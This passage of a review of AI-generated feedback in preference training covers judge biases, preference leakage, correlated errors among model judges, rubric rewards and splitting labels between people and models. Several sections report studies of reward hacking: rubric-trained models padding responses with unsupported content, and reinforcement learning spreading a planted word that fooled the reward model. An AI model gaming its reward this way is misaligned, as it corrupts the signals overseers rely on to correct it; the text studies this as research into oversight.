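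These results came from small models and three tasks on which preference training was known to work. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, but neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement once they corrected for response length.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

The most serious challenge to AI feedback was that a strong model able to judge answers could instead write them for the weaker model to imitate. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with several open models. The usual method fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them further on GPT-4's preferences. The second step often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, but fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat the two-step method for every model tested.

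Sharma and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent benefit came from using a stronger model as judge than as teacher. GPT-4 also evaluated the results. This should have helped the models trained on its preferences, but GPT-4 may also have favoured answers that imitated its own. They caution against applying the result to human feedback, because people find comparing answers easier than writing them, whereas for a language model, writing one answer can be cheaper than comparing two.

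However, a stronger judge can't explain every gain. In the direct-scoring test on helpful dialogue, the judge and the model being trained started as the same model, and evaluators still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

The finding that human and AI labels are equally good has held up only in part. *RLTHF* (2025) used DPO to train models on labels from either people or GPT-4o. On Reddit summaries, human labels gave a win rate of 60.2% and AI labels 59.2%. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, which Lee and colleagues had also used, human labels did clearly better, at 55.7% against 49.2%. The earlier comparison used different training methods and models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that equal performance on one task doesn't guarantee it on others.

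*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also supports direct scoring. It measured how often labels from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, matched human preferences. Scoring each response separately gave 79% agreement on summaries, 74% on helpfulness and 82% on harmlessness, against 73%, 68% and 60% when the model chose between two responses. Some of this gap may come from how the paper handled the order in which the two responses were shown. It averaged the agreement rates for the two orders instead of averaging the probabilities before choosing, so a verdict that changed with the order counted as half right. The same tests also showed that safety training can interfere with machine labelling of harmful material, because it led Llama 3 to give so many invalid judgements on harmlessness that there was no usable result.

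### Rubrics for answers that no program can check

A rubric, like a constitution, describes in words what makes a response good, but the judge can score each criterion separately instead of giving one overall verdict. Rubrics spread as developers tried to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

Models now write many of the rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model a question and a reference answer and has it list criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Essential criteria cover facts that a response must include to be valid, while optional ones might cover style. In the version for science questions that Lambert reproduces, the model writes 7 to 20 criteria, giving pitfalls a weight of –1 or –2 and the other kinds weights from 1 to 5.

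An AI judge then turns the criteria into a reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to research a question and write a report, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. Dividing by 4 gives a number s between 0 and 1, and the rubric reward is

Σ(w × s) / Σw,

where w is the weight of each criterion. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1 and the judge scores them 4, 2 and 0, the reward is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/9, or about 0.72. This makes up half the total reward. Citations and format count for 20% each, and the use of search tools for 10%.

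*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a tool to score each criterion that has a checkable answer. The judge only copies the relevant value from the response and passes it to the tool. The judge scores the other criteria itself, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1.

Automatic checks can be wrong as well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes tasks that a model had failed in all four attempts. Some of these failures were false, most often because the reference solution and the checking program contained the same mistake, so the program rejected every correct answer. The developers now trust such a result only after an independent check puts the expected answer back into the original problem.

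A response can also meet a rubric without being good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific tasks. With weak judges, the rewards rose, but scores from a panel of stronger models did not improve to match. Better judges reduced this problem, but the responses still became more complete while their accuracy, concision and overall quality fell. This is probably because most criteria reward a response for including something, so an extra false claim doesn't lower the reward unless a criterion happens to cover it. The panel was also made up of AI models, although the researchers had calibrated it against experts.

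Machine-written rubrics may be about as useful as human ones for some purposes. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a small model on 19,000 rubrics from a larger one, then had three versions of DeepSeek-V3 revise their writing using the small model's criteria. The overall scores equalled those from human-curated rubrics for one version and were 0.022 and 0.026 higher for the other two, with scores between 0.80 and 0.86. But this tested the rubrics as advice for revision, which is less demanding than using them as a training reward, where a model has many chances to exploit a badly written criterion.

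### What developers do now

Lambert reports that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and has updated the constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic has also experimented with principles written by members of the public. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models to refer to its written safety policies. Labelling has also changed since 2022. Developers now more often have the judge explain its reasoning and then choose, instead of reading off the probabilities of two letters.

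Self-critique has become part of training in other ways. DeepSeek-V4, as described earlier, learns partly from its own scores against rubrics. According to Lambert, the software company Cursor had its coding model Composer 2.5 review its own attempts against a list of common bugs, so people didn't have to label individual attempts. When the model found a bug, it inserted a hint at that point in the attempt. Training then made the model behave without the hint more like it did with the hint.

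Developers still buy human preferences, and NVIDIA has bought them from the labelling company Scale AI. A serious collection effort can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and buyers often have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks in advance. Labels work best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a new model may need a new batch. This favours machine labels, which a developer can produce whenever the model changes. Some companies get human preferences from their own customers instead. Midjourney, for example, offers several images for each request and trains on the ones people select.

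Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback but expects larger projects to add human data eventually. He thinks human preferences may give developers finer control over a product's behaviour, though he says nobody has studied whether they do. The leading laboratories' continued spending on human data shows that they value it, but they disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much it improves their models.

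### Is human feedback noisy and AI feedback biased?

Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise (random errors) and low bias (errors that consistently go the same way), while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. He cites no study for this. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, similarly describes AI feedback as generally more consistent and human feedback as better suited to subjective questions, but it too asserts this without measurements.

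More labels can reduce noise but not bias. If three people each independently pick the better response 75% of the time, their majority will be right 84% of the time. Asking a model three times does not improve accuracy if it makes the same mistake each time.

Some of the evidence fits the rule. The agreement rate of 73–77% on Reddit summaries shows that human labels vary widely, although some of that variation may reflect real differences in taste. In the annotation tests described earlier, GPT-3.5 usually gave the same answer when asked the same question again. When Lee and colleagues averaged a model's verdicts over several lines of reasoning, its agreement with people fell. Averaging should have helped if most of the model's errors had been random.

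The claim that human data has low bias is harder to defend, because it holds only if the right people are asked the right question. Anthropic's instructions led its early annotators to consistently reward evasive answers, and collecting more labels under those instructions would have repeated the error. Lee and colleagues also warn that people may favour longer responses, a preference that AI judges can share.

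"Bias" also has to be measured against a standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person would choose a response with the probability that a model would. On that definition, any consistent difference from human choices is bias in the model, and human preferences are unbiased by assumption. A fair test of Lambert's rule would need repeated labels from many people and several models on the same pairs, and an independent way to tell which response was better. An expert might be able to judge a factual answer, but for the tone of a reply, the only standard may be more people's preferences.

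## Systematic errors in AI feedback

Low noise can make AI feedback look more reliable than it is, because a judge that gives the same verdict every time may be repeating the same mistake.

### Consistency and correctness

In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 4,210 comments that surgeons made to trainees during operations. It scored each comment from 1 to 5 on six qualities, then scored them all a second time. Two people with surgical knowledge rated 30 of the comments.

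The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o – p_e) / (1 – p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the share expected if each gave their usual mix of labels at random. If two raters each call 80% of comments clear, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. For scores from 1 to 5, the study used a weighted version that counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 1 against 2.

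| Quality | Two people | Two GPT-4o runs | GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Urgency | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Actionability | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Timeliness | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Reflection | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's timeliness scores were almost perfectly consistent when repeated, but they agreed only moderately with the human scores. This consistency is expected because Kocielnik and colleagues used a setting that makes the model give its most probable answer nearly every time.

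On four of the six qualities, GPT-4o agreed with the two people better than they agreed with each other, so the table doesn't show that it is a worse rater than a person. This comparison favors the model, because it used the average of the two people's scores, which is less noisy than either person's scores. The figures are also rough because there were only 30 comments. For example, the 95% interval for agreement between GPT-4o and people on timeliness runs from 0.32 to 0.76.

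Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next also scored the full set with the same instructions. Their average agreement with GPT-4o was 0.53 and 0.60, respectively. When two models score the same comment differently, at least one is wrong, even if each gives the same score every time.

### Order and length

A judge that compares two responses may favour one because of its position. Researchers can measure this by showing each pair in both orders and counting the verdicts that change, or by randomising the order and checking whether the judge picks one position too often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) randomised the order of 1,000 pairs for nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges were warned against this bias in the prompt, but all nine still leaned towards the response labelled A.

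The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and average the results, as in the RLAIF method described earlier. This doubles the number of judgements. It cancels a consistent bias towards one position, but if the verdict flips with the order, the average is close to a tie and doesn't show which response is better. Developers can drop such pairs or have a person judge them.

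Length is harder to deal with, because a longer response may be more complete and therefore better. Researchers check for length bias by testing whether longer responses win more often than their quality explains. They can then estimate how strongly the verdicts depend on the difference in length and predict the verdicts for responses of equal length. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used test in which a GPT-4 model compares responses, gives length less influence than the first version did. Correcting for length can change a conclusion, as it did for the fourth dataset that Lee and colleagues tried.

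### Favouring its own answers and similar models

AI judges also tend to favour their own responses. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that GPT-4 Preview, the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0, ranked itself one place higher than human voters ranked it on Arena. A one-place difference for one model is weak evidence of how large the bias is.

Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem, because the new judge may be too similar to the model it is judging. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models decide whether other models' answers to exam questions were right, without showing them the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had been right less often on a multiple-choice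 version of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

A judge can overrate a model that shares its mistakes, even if it doesn't favour the model's style. If the judge relies on its own knowledge, it will accept any wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and the model it is judging answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge will mark 64 of the model's answers as right, which is 4 too many. If they picked their wrong answers at random, they would match on only about 5, and the total would be about 60. That total would be accurate only because the wrong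 answers the judge accepted offset the 5 right answers it rejected.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to grade other models. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and some did so especially for models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they sometimes didn't know the correct answers themselves. The researchers propose checking each combination of judge and model against correct answers, because a correction that suits one model may be wrong for another.

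### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model that learned from the judge's own answers, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small model, on each set of answers. The three models that had supplied the answers then judged the fine-tuned copies' responses against each other.

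For each student, the calculation is

(win rate with its own teacher as judge – average win rate) / average win rate,

where the average covers its own teacher and the rival student's teacher. The preference leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is (60 – 50)/50, or 20%.

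The score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini. It was almost zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias is common but not universal. The bias weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when the judges were from older series by the same companies.

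The score of 23.6% came from students that imitated the teacher's answers. It was only 5.2% when students learned from the teacher's preferences through DPO. AI feedback may therefore cause less leakage than training on machine-written answers, though this comparison covers only one pair of teachers.

The judges were little better than chance at recognising their own students' responses. But a small text classifier could tell which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time, so the students had picked up something distinctive, and part of it was style. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style. Removing their formatting instead cut the score to 9.8%, and changing their wording cut it to 11.2%.

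Li and colleagues also tried to correct a GPT-4 judge on human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly chose the related model's response than wrongly rejected it. The difference was initially 17.8 percentage points. Changing the prompt and paraphrasing the responses made it slightly worse, and having the judge reason first reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples worked best, reducing it to 7.3. Paraphrasing isn't a dependable remedy, since it helped in the earlier test but not here.

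### Why several models are weaker than several people

As in the transcription of the French directories, a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two judges that are each wrong on 10% of items will both be wrong on 1% of items if their errors are independent, and on 10% if their errors are identical.

Overall agreement is a poor way to tell these cases apart, because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of items. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a set of four-option exam questions, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On questions that mostly had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

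Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but models from different companies could also make very similar ones. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although their developers have announced no connection between the two models.

More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues found the same in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for chance much as kappa does. They compared only models of similar ability from different developers, so the result doesn't come from developers reusing their own models. If the trend continues, better judges will make fewer mistakes, but other judges will be less likely to catch those that remain.

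Kohli calculated what this overlap does to a panel. The nine judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Each sentence pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

n / (1 + (n – 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Here ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many judges with this correlation one adds, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. For two judges that are each wrong on 10% of items, the same correlation means that both are wrong on about 4.5%.

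All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02%. Any labelling system that accepts an answer because several models agree on it therefore risks accepting their shared errors.

The usual ways of making a panel more varied didn't help. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven companies, the panel was worth 1.9 votes. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. The full panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On a second dataset the panel did worse than the best judge, at 77.7% against 84.2%. But a developer without human labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

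Panels of people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kind of task, about twice as many as the models. Part of that advantage exists because the study treated the majority human label as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people shared could not count as an error.

Larger panels of models give similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes when each answer was either right or wrong. The 32 judges reproduced the full spread of human answers as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly picked people did, depending on the dataset.

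A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

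Choosing judges that differ from one another also helps. When Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them, their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25–56% and the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the top six individually and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, but the strong judges had been duplicating each other's judgments. The gain in accuracy is small, though, and finding the right replacements requires human labels.

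### What optimisation adds

A judge will be less reliable in training than its accuracy on ordinary responses suggests, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, including those the judge scores too highly.

When a judge picks the best of several responses, its errors affect a larger share of the results, even though it is no less accurate on each response. Suppose 2% of a model's responses are poor but use a trick that earns the judge's top score. In a random sample of responses, the trick fools the judge only 2% of the time. But if the model writes 16 responses to every prompt and the judge picks the best, a trick response will win on 28% of prompts (1 – 0.98^16). With 100 responses per prompt, it will win on 87%.

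Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the model until the trick is no longer rare. Developers commonly limit this by training the model to maximise

reward – β × distance from the original model,

where the distance is a measure of how much the probabilities of its responses have changed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A larger β keeps the responses closer to the kind that the reward model learned from, but it also leaves less room for improvement. The penalty limits how far training can exploit a mistake in the reward and does nothing to correct it.

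In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested a related problem in a controlled experiment. They prepared a model that tended to include an irrelevant word, "AI", in its better responses but not in its worse ones. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learned from these rankings. The word appeared in 19% of the model's responses before reinforcement learning and in nearly all of them afterwards.

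Given two responses with similar content, the AI labeller, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its labels scored the one with the word higher 77% of the time. The labels recorded which responses won but not why, and the winners usually contained the word. Testing only the labeller would have missed this problem, so developers need to test the reward model as well.

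The researchers planted this link between quality and the word, and the word did not spread when they made the two kinds of response about equally good. Real training data may seldom contain such a strong link. But in the rubric experiments described earlier, rewards rose without a matching improvement in the responses, which shows that training can exploit a weak judge even without a planted link. To find out how reliable a judge is in training, developers should therefore test it on responses from the model being trained, and repeat the test as the model changes.

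### Human raters have biases too

People can also reward the wrong things. Hahm and colleagues gave human and AI labellers the same task and found similar results. When GPT-4.1 was the labeller, only the preferred response contained the planted word in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected response contained it in 0.1%. With human labellers, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

Length and order also affect people's ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had about nine people read and rate each of 200 AI responses from 1 to 100, while another group rated recordings of the same responses. Readers rated longer responses 4.9 points higher for each step in length, which appears to be one standard deviation. People also rated the response they saw second about 2.6 points higher than the first, whereas Kohli's AI judges tended to favour the first. Both effects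 are small compared with the average gap of 42 points between two written responses when a reader preferred one, but they could easily decide a close comparison.

GPT-4o rated the same written responses, and its scores differed from the human averages by 14 points on average. Its scores were about 10 points higher than those from the people who had originally held these conversations, while the new human readers' scores were within half a point of the original participants' scores. If GPT-4o overrated all responses equally, this wouldn't affect a choice between two of them, but too many would pass a fixed cut-off.

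The original users scored the responses no higher on average than the outsiders did, which is weak evidence that flattery did not sway them. A flattering response should please the person it addresses more than an outsider. But the average could hide a preference for the most flattering responses, and the comparison can't reveal flattery that appeals to outsiders just as much.

Individual human ratings were very noisy. For written responses, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.24, on a scale where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from the responses. The average of nine people's ratings reached 0.74. But averaging would not remove a preference for long answers that most of the raters shared, so collecting more human labels would not fix length bias, and neither would adding more AI judges.

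## Dividing feedback between human and machine raters

Human and AI raters both make systematic mistakes, but often on different items, so combining them could be more accurate than using either alone. The hard part is deciding which items people should label. A developer can send them the items on which the AI rater has low confidence, or the pairs of responses whose AI labels don't fit the pattern a reward model has learned from the rest. Alternatively, people can label a random sample, and the developer can use the differences between their labels and the AI's to correct the training as a whole.

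### Splitting by the AI rater's confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a confidence-based split on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the expert label.

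The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned for the task. It broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and used them to reach a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33. The majority verdict became the AI's label, and the share of runs that reached it became the confidence score. For example, if 24 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.73. The score could not fall below 0.5 because there were only two possible verdicts.

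The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Single human raters, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, were right on 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human labels for those 280 sentences and AI labels for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

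The improvement over the AI alone is

gain = share of items sent to people × (human accuracy – AI accuracy on those items).

The gain here is 280/1,918 × (71.3% – 60.5%), or about 1.6 percentage points, which is 30 more correct labels. It is small because the sentences on which people were more accurate than the AI made up only one in seven. The same figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%, so giving people those as well would have lost far more correct labels than it gained.

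This is selective prediction in which people answer the items the model abstains on, and it needs a well-chosen threshold. Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it gave close to the highest combined accuracy on these same 1,918 sentences, and they had no separate data to test it on. Some of the 1.6-point gain may therefore be luck, but probably not all of it, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

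### Helping the human raters

The AI's research may still be useful on sentences where its verdict is unreliable. To test this, the team divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, with several warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

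| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Raters who saw the evidence without a verdict did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more where the AI was right, but also led raters to accept many of its mistakes, a problem called over-reliance. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

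Showing raters only the AI's verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Raters who saw only the verdict were less accurate when the AI was wrong, but the drop was small enough to be chance. Another group saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because it gave them twice as much to read as any other version and many ignored it. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much when the team offered double pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

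The team then collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence, to get a majority verdict on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%.

The evidence may not account for all of the improvement, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again and had gained practice. In a later round, single unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, and the combined system reached 90.3% without any assistance. By then, showing raters the evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than giving them no help. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, could therefore keep using it after it has started to make raters less accurate.

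### The same approach on other tasks

Jain also led a broader follow-up, published in October 2026 as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It covers 3,957 items from eight datasets, including factual questions, action plans that may be unsafe, and transcripts in which an AI system may be lying. At least three people labelled each item, and the researchers compared the most common human answer with the answers of Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

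The results supported the finding that people and AI make different mistakes. People were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7%, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would therefore be right on 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7). Human mistakes were also less correlated with a model's mistakes (0.41) than the two models' mistakes were with each other (0.60), which is a reason to pair a model with a person rather than with a second model.

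These figures probably overstate what is available on ordinary tasks. The researchers wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they excluded any on which a test model was right at least 70% of the time.

Shi and colleagues found that splitting the work between a person and a model brought no gain on average. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing, setting the rules for choosing between person and model on one part of the data and testing them on another. Even when they counted only the rule that did best on the test items in each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the two raters alone, though some combinations gained.

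The main obstacle was that the confidence scores poorly separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemini the figure was 68%. Calibrating the scores didn't reliably help because it changes their values much more than their order, which also limits calibration in auto-labelling.

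Raters again over-relied on assistance when given two new kinds. In one, they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, without confidence scores. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. On items that Sonnet answered wrongly by itself, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the list of answers. On items that Gemini answered wrongly, the majority's accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with the divided questions.

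Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the divided questions, because people did better on items the models got right. Those improvements add little to a combined system, which could already use the models' correct answers. The loss can also matter for safety, as unaided raters recognised 89.7% of a set of unsafe action plans, but only 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the divided questions.

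The study could not confirm that it assigned people to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the effect. It also didn't test evidence without verdicts, the only form of help that had worked in fact-checking. It is still unknown whether that result carries over to other tasks.

### Letting AI judges abstain

Dividing labels between humans and a machine can raise average accuracy without guaranteeing a given level of quality for the machine's labels. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides such a guarantee for AI judges that compare two responses. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and an allowed risk of missing it, such as 10%. The method then finds a confidence threshold above which the judge meets the target with at least 90% probability, and the judge abstains below that threshold. The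 guarantee covers only the pairs that the judge labels, whereas PAC labelling limits mistakes across the whole dataset.

The method uses a calibration set of about 500 pairs with human labels. Starting with the highest threshold, it counts how many pairs the judge would label and how often the judge disagrees with people. It then calculates how likely a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would be to do at least as well by luck. If 100 pairs are above the threshold, such a judge would disagree on five or fewer about 6% of the time, and on six or fewer about 12% of the time. The allowed risk is 10%, so five disagreements pass and six fail.

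The method lowers the threshold until one fails the test, then uses the last one that passed. As in PAC labelling, the guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure, because the method can then choose a bad threshold only if the highest bad one passes the test.

The number of pairs the judge can label depends on the quality of its confidence scores. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker judges were all overconfident, whether the judges stated their confidence in words or the researchers read it from the probabilities of the answers. They propose imitating a group of annotators instead. They prompt the judge five times, each time with a few examples of one person's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. On one set of chatbot answers, this method cut GPT-4 Turbo's average calibration error from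 0.22 to about 0.10.

Each pair goes first to a small model, Mistral 7B, to save money. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4 Turbo, each with its own confidence threshold. On Reddit summaries, with a target of 90%, the three judges together labelled 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. Accepting GPT-4 Turbo's answer whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 covered 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of runs. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, the three judges labelled 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of runs.

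These models are now several generations old, but the procedure works with any judge. Its main limitation is that it escalates only to stronger models, never to people, so 37% of the Arena pairs and 44% of the summary pairs ended up without a label. Leaving these pairs out of the training data would remove many of the closer choices. They could be sent to people instead, but people also find them harder. When the researchers collected extra human labels for the Arena pairs, an average of 90.2% of people agreed with the majority on pairs that the judges labelled, compared with 81.5% on pairs where the judges abstained.

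### Using a reward model to find mislabelled pairs

*RLTHF*, the Microsoft project whose comparison of human and AI labels came up earlier, looks for suspect labels after the AI has labelled everything. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, a reward model trains on those labels, and the reward model then scores the same pairs. The useful quantity is

gap = score of the response GPT-4o chose – score of the response it rejected.

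A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data, while a negative gap means the label goes against that pattern. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers summaries that mention the writer's main problem, but in one pair it chose a summary that leaves the problem out. The reward model will probably score the rejected summary higher, making the gap negative.

Each round then has four steps:

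1. Sort the pairs by gap.
2. Reverse the labels with the most negative gaps, which are very likely to be wrong, without asking anyone.
3. Have people label the next most suspect pairs.
4. Train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on machine labels from pairs with larger gaps.

To concentrate the human work, the rounds use only a random quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model relabels the whole dataset. In total, people labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue dataset (roughly 9,700) and 7% of the pairs of Reddit summaries (roughly 6,500).

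GPT-4o matched the reference labels on 74.7% of test pairs for dialogue and 78.8% for summaries. The reward models from these rounds matched them on 89.6% and 88.0%. The next table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred a model trained on each set of labels to one only fine-tuned on example answers.

| Labels used in training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
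| GPT-4o, with people labelling suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Choosing suspect pairs clearly beat choosing the same number at random. But the last two rows show a problem with the experiment. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, and the researchers believed many were wrong. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the labels that conflicted with its scores (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries), and treated the resulting labels as correct.

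The people in this experiment therefore never made a mistake, even on the hardest pairs. The reference labels also came partly from a reward model, which probably made them easier for another reward model to learn. Real annotators might bring a smaller gain. The correction also affects the earlier finding that human labels clearly beat GPT-4o's on dialogue, because the original human labels led by less than two points.

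The method still needed human labels. In a dialogue test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy was about 76% after five rounds without human labels, compared with 88% when people took part.

The method can miss systematic errors. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and a wrong label that favours a long answer will have a large positive gap. The label will then look reliable, so it won't be sent to a person for correction. *RLTHF* has users check a few of the pairs with the largest gaps, less than 0.1% of the data, and rewrite the instructions if they often disagree with the labels. This could reveal a severe misunderstanding, but a moderate bias would probably go unnoticed in such a small sample.

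### Correcting the training loss

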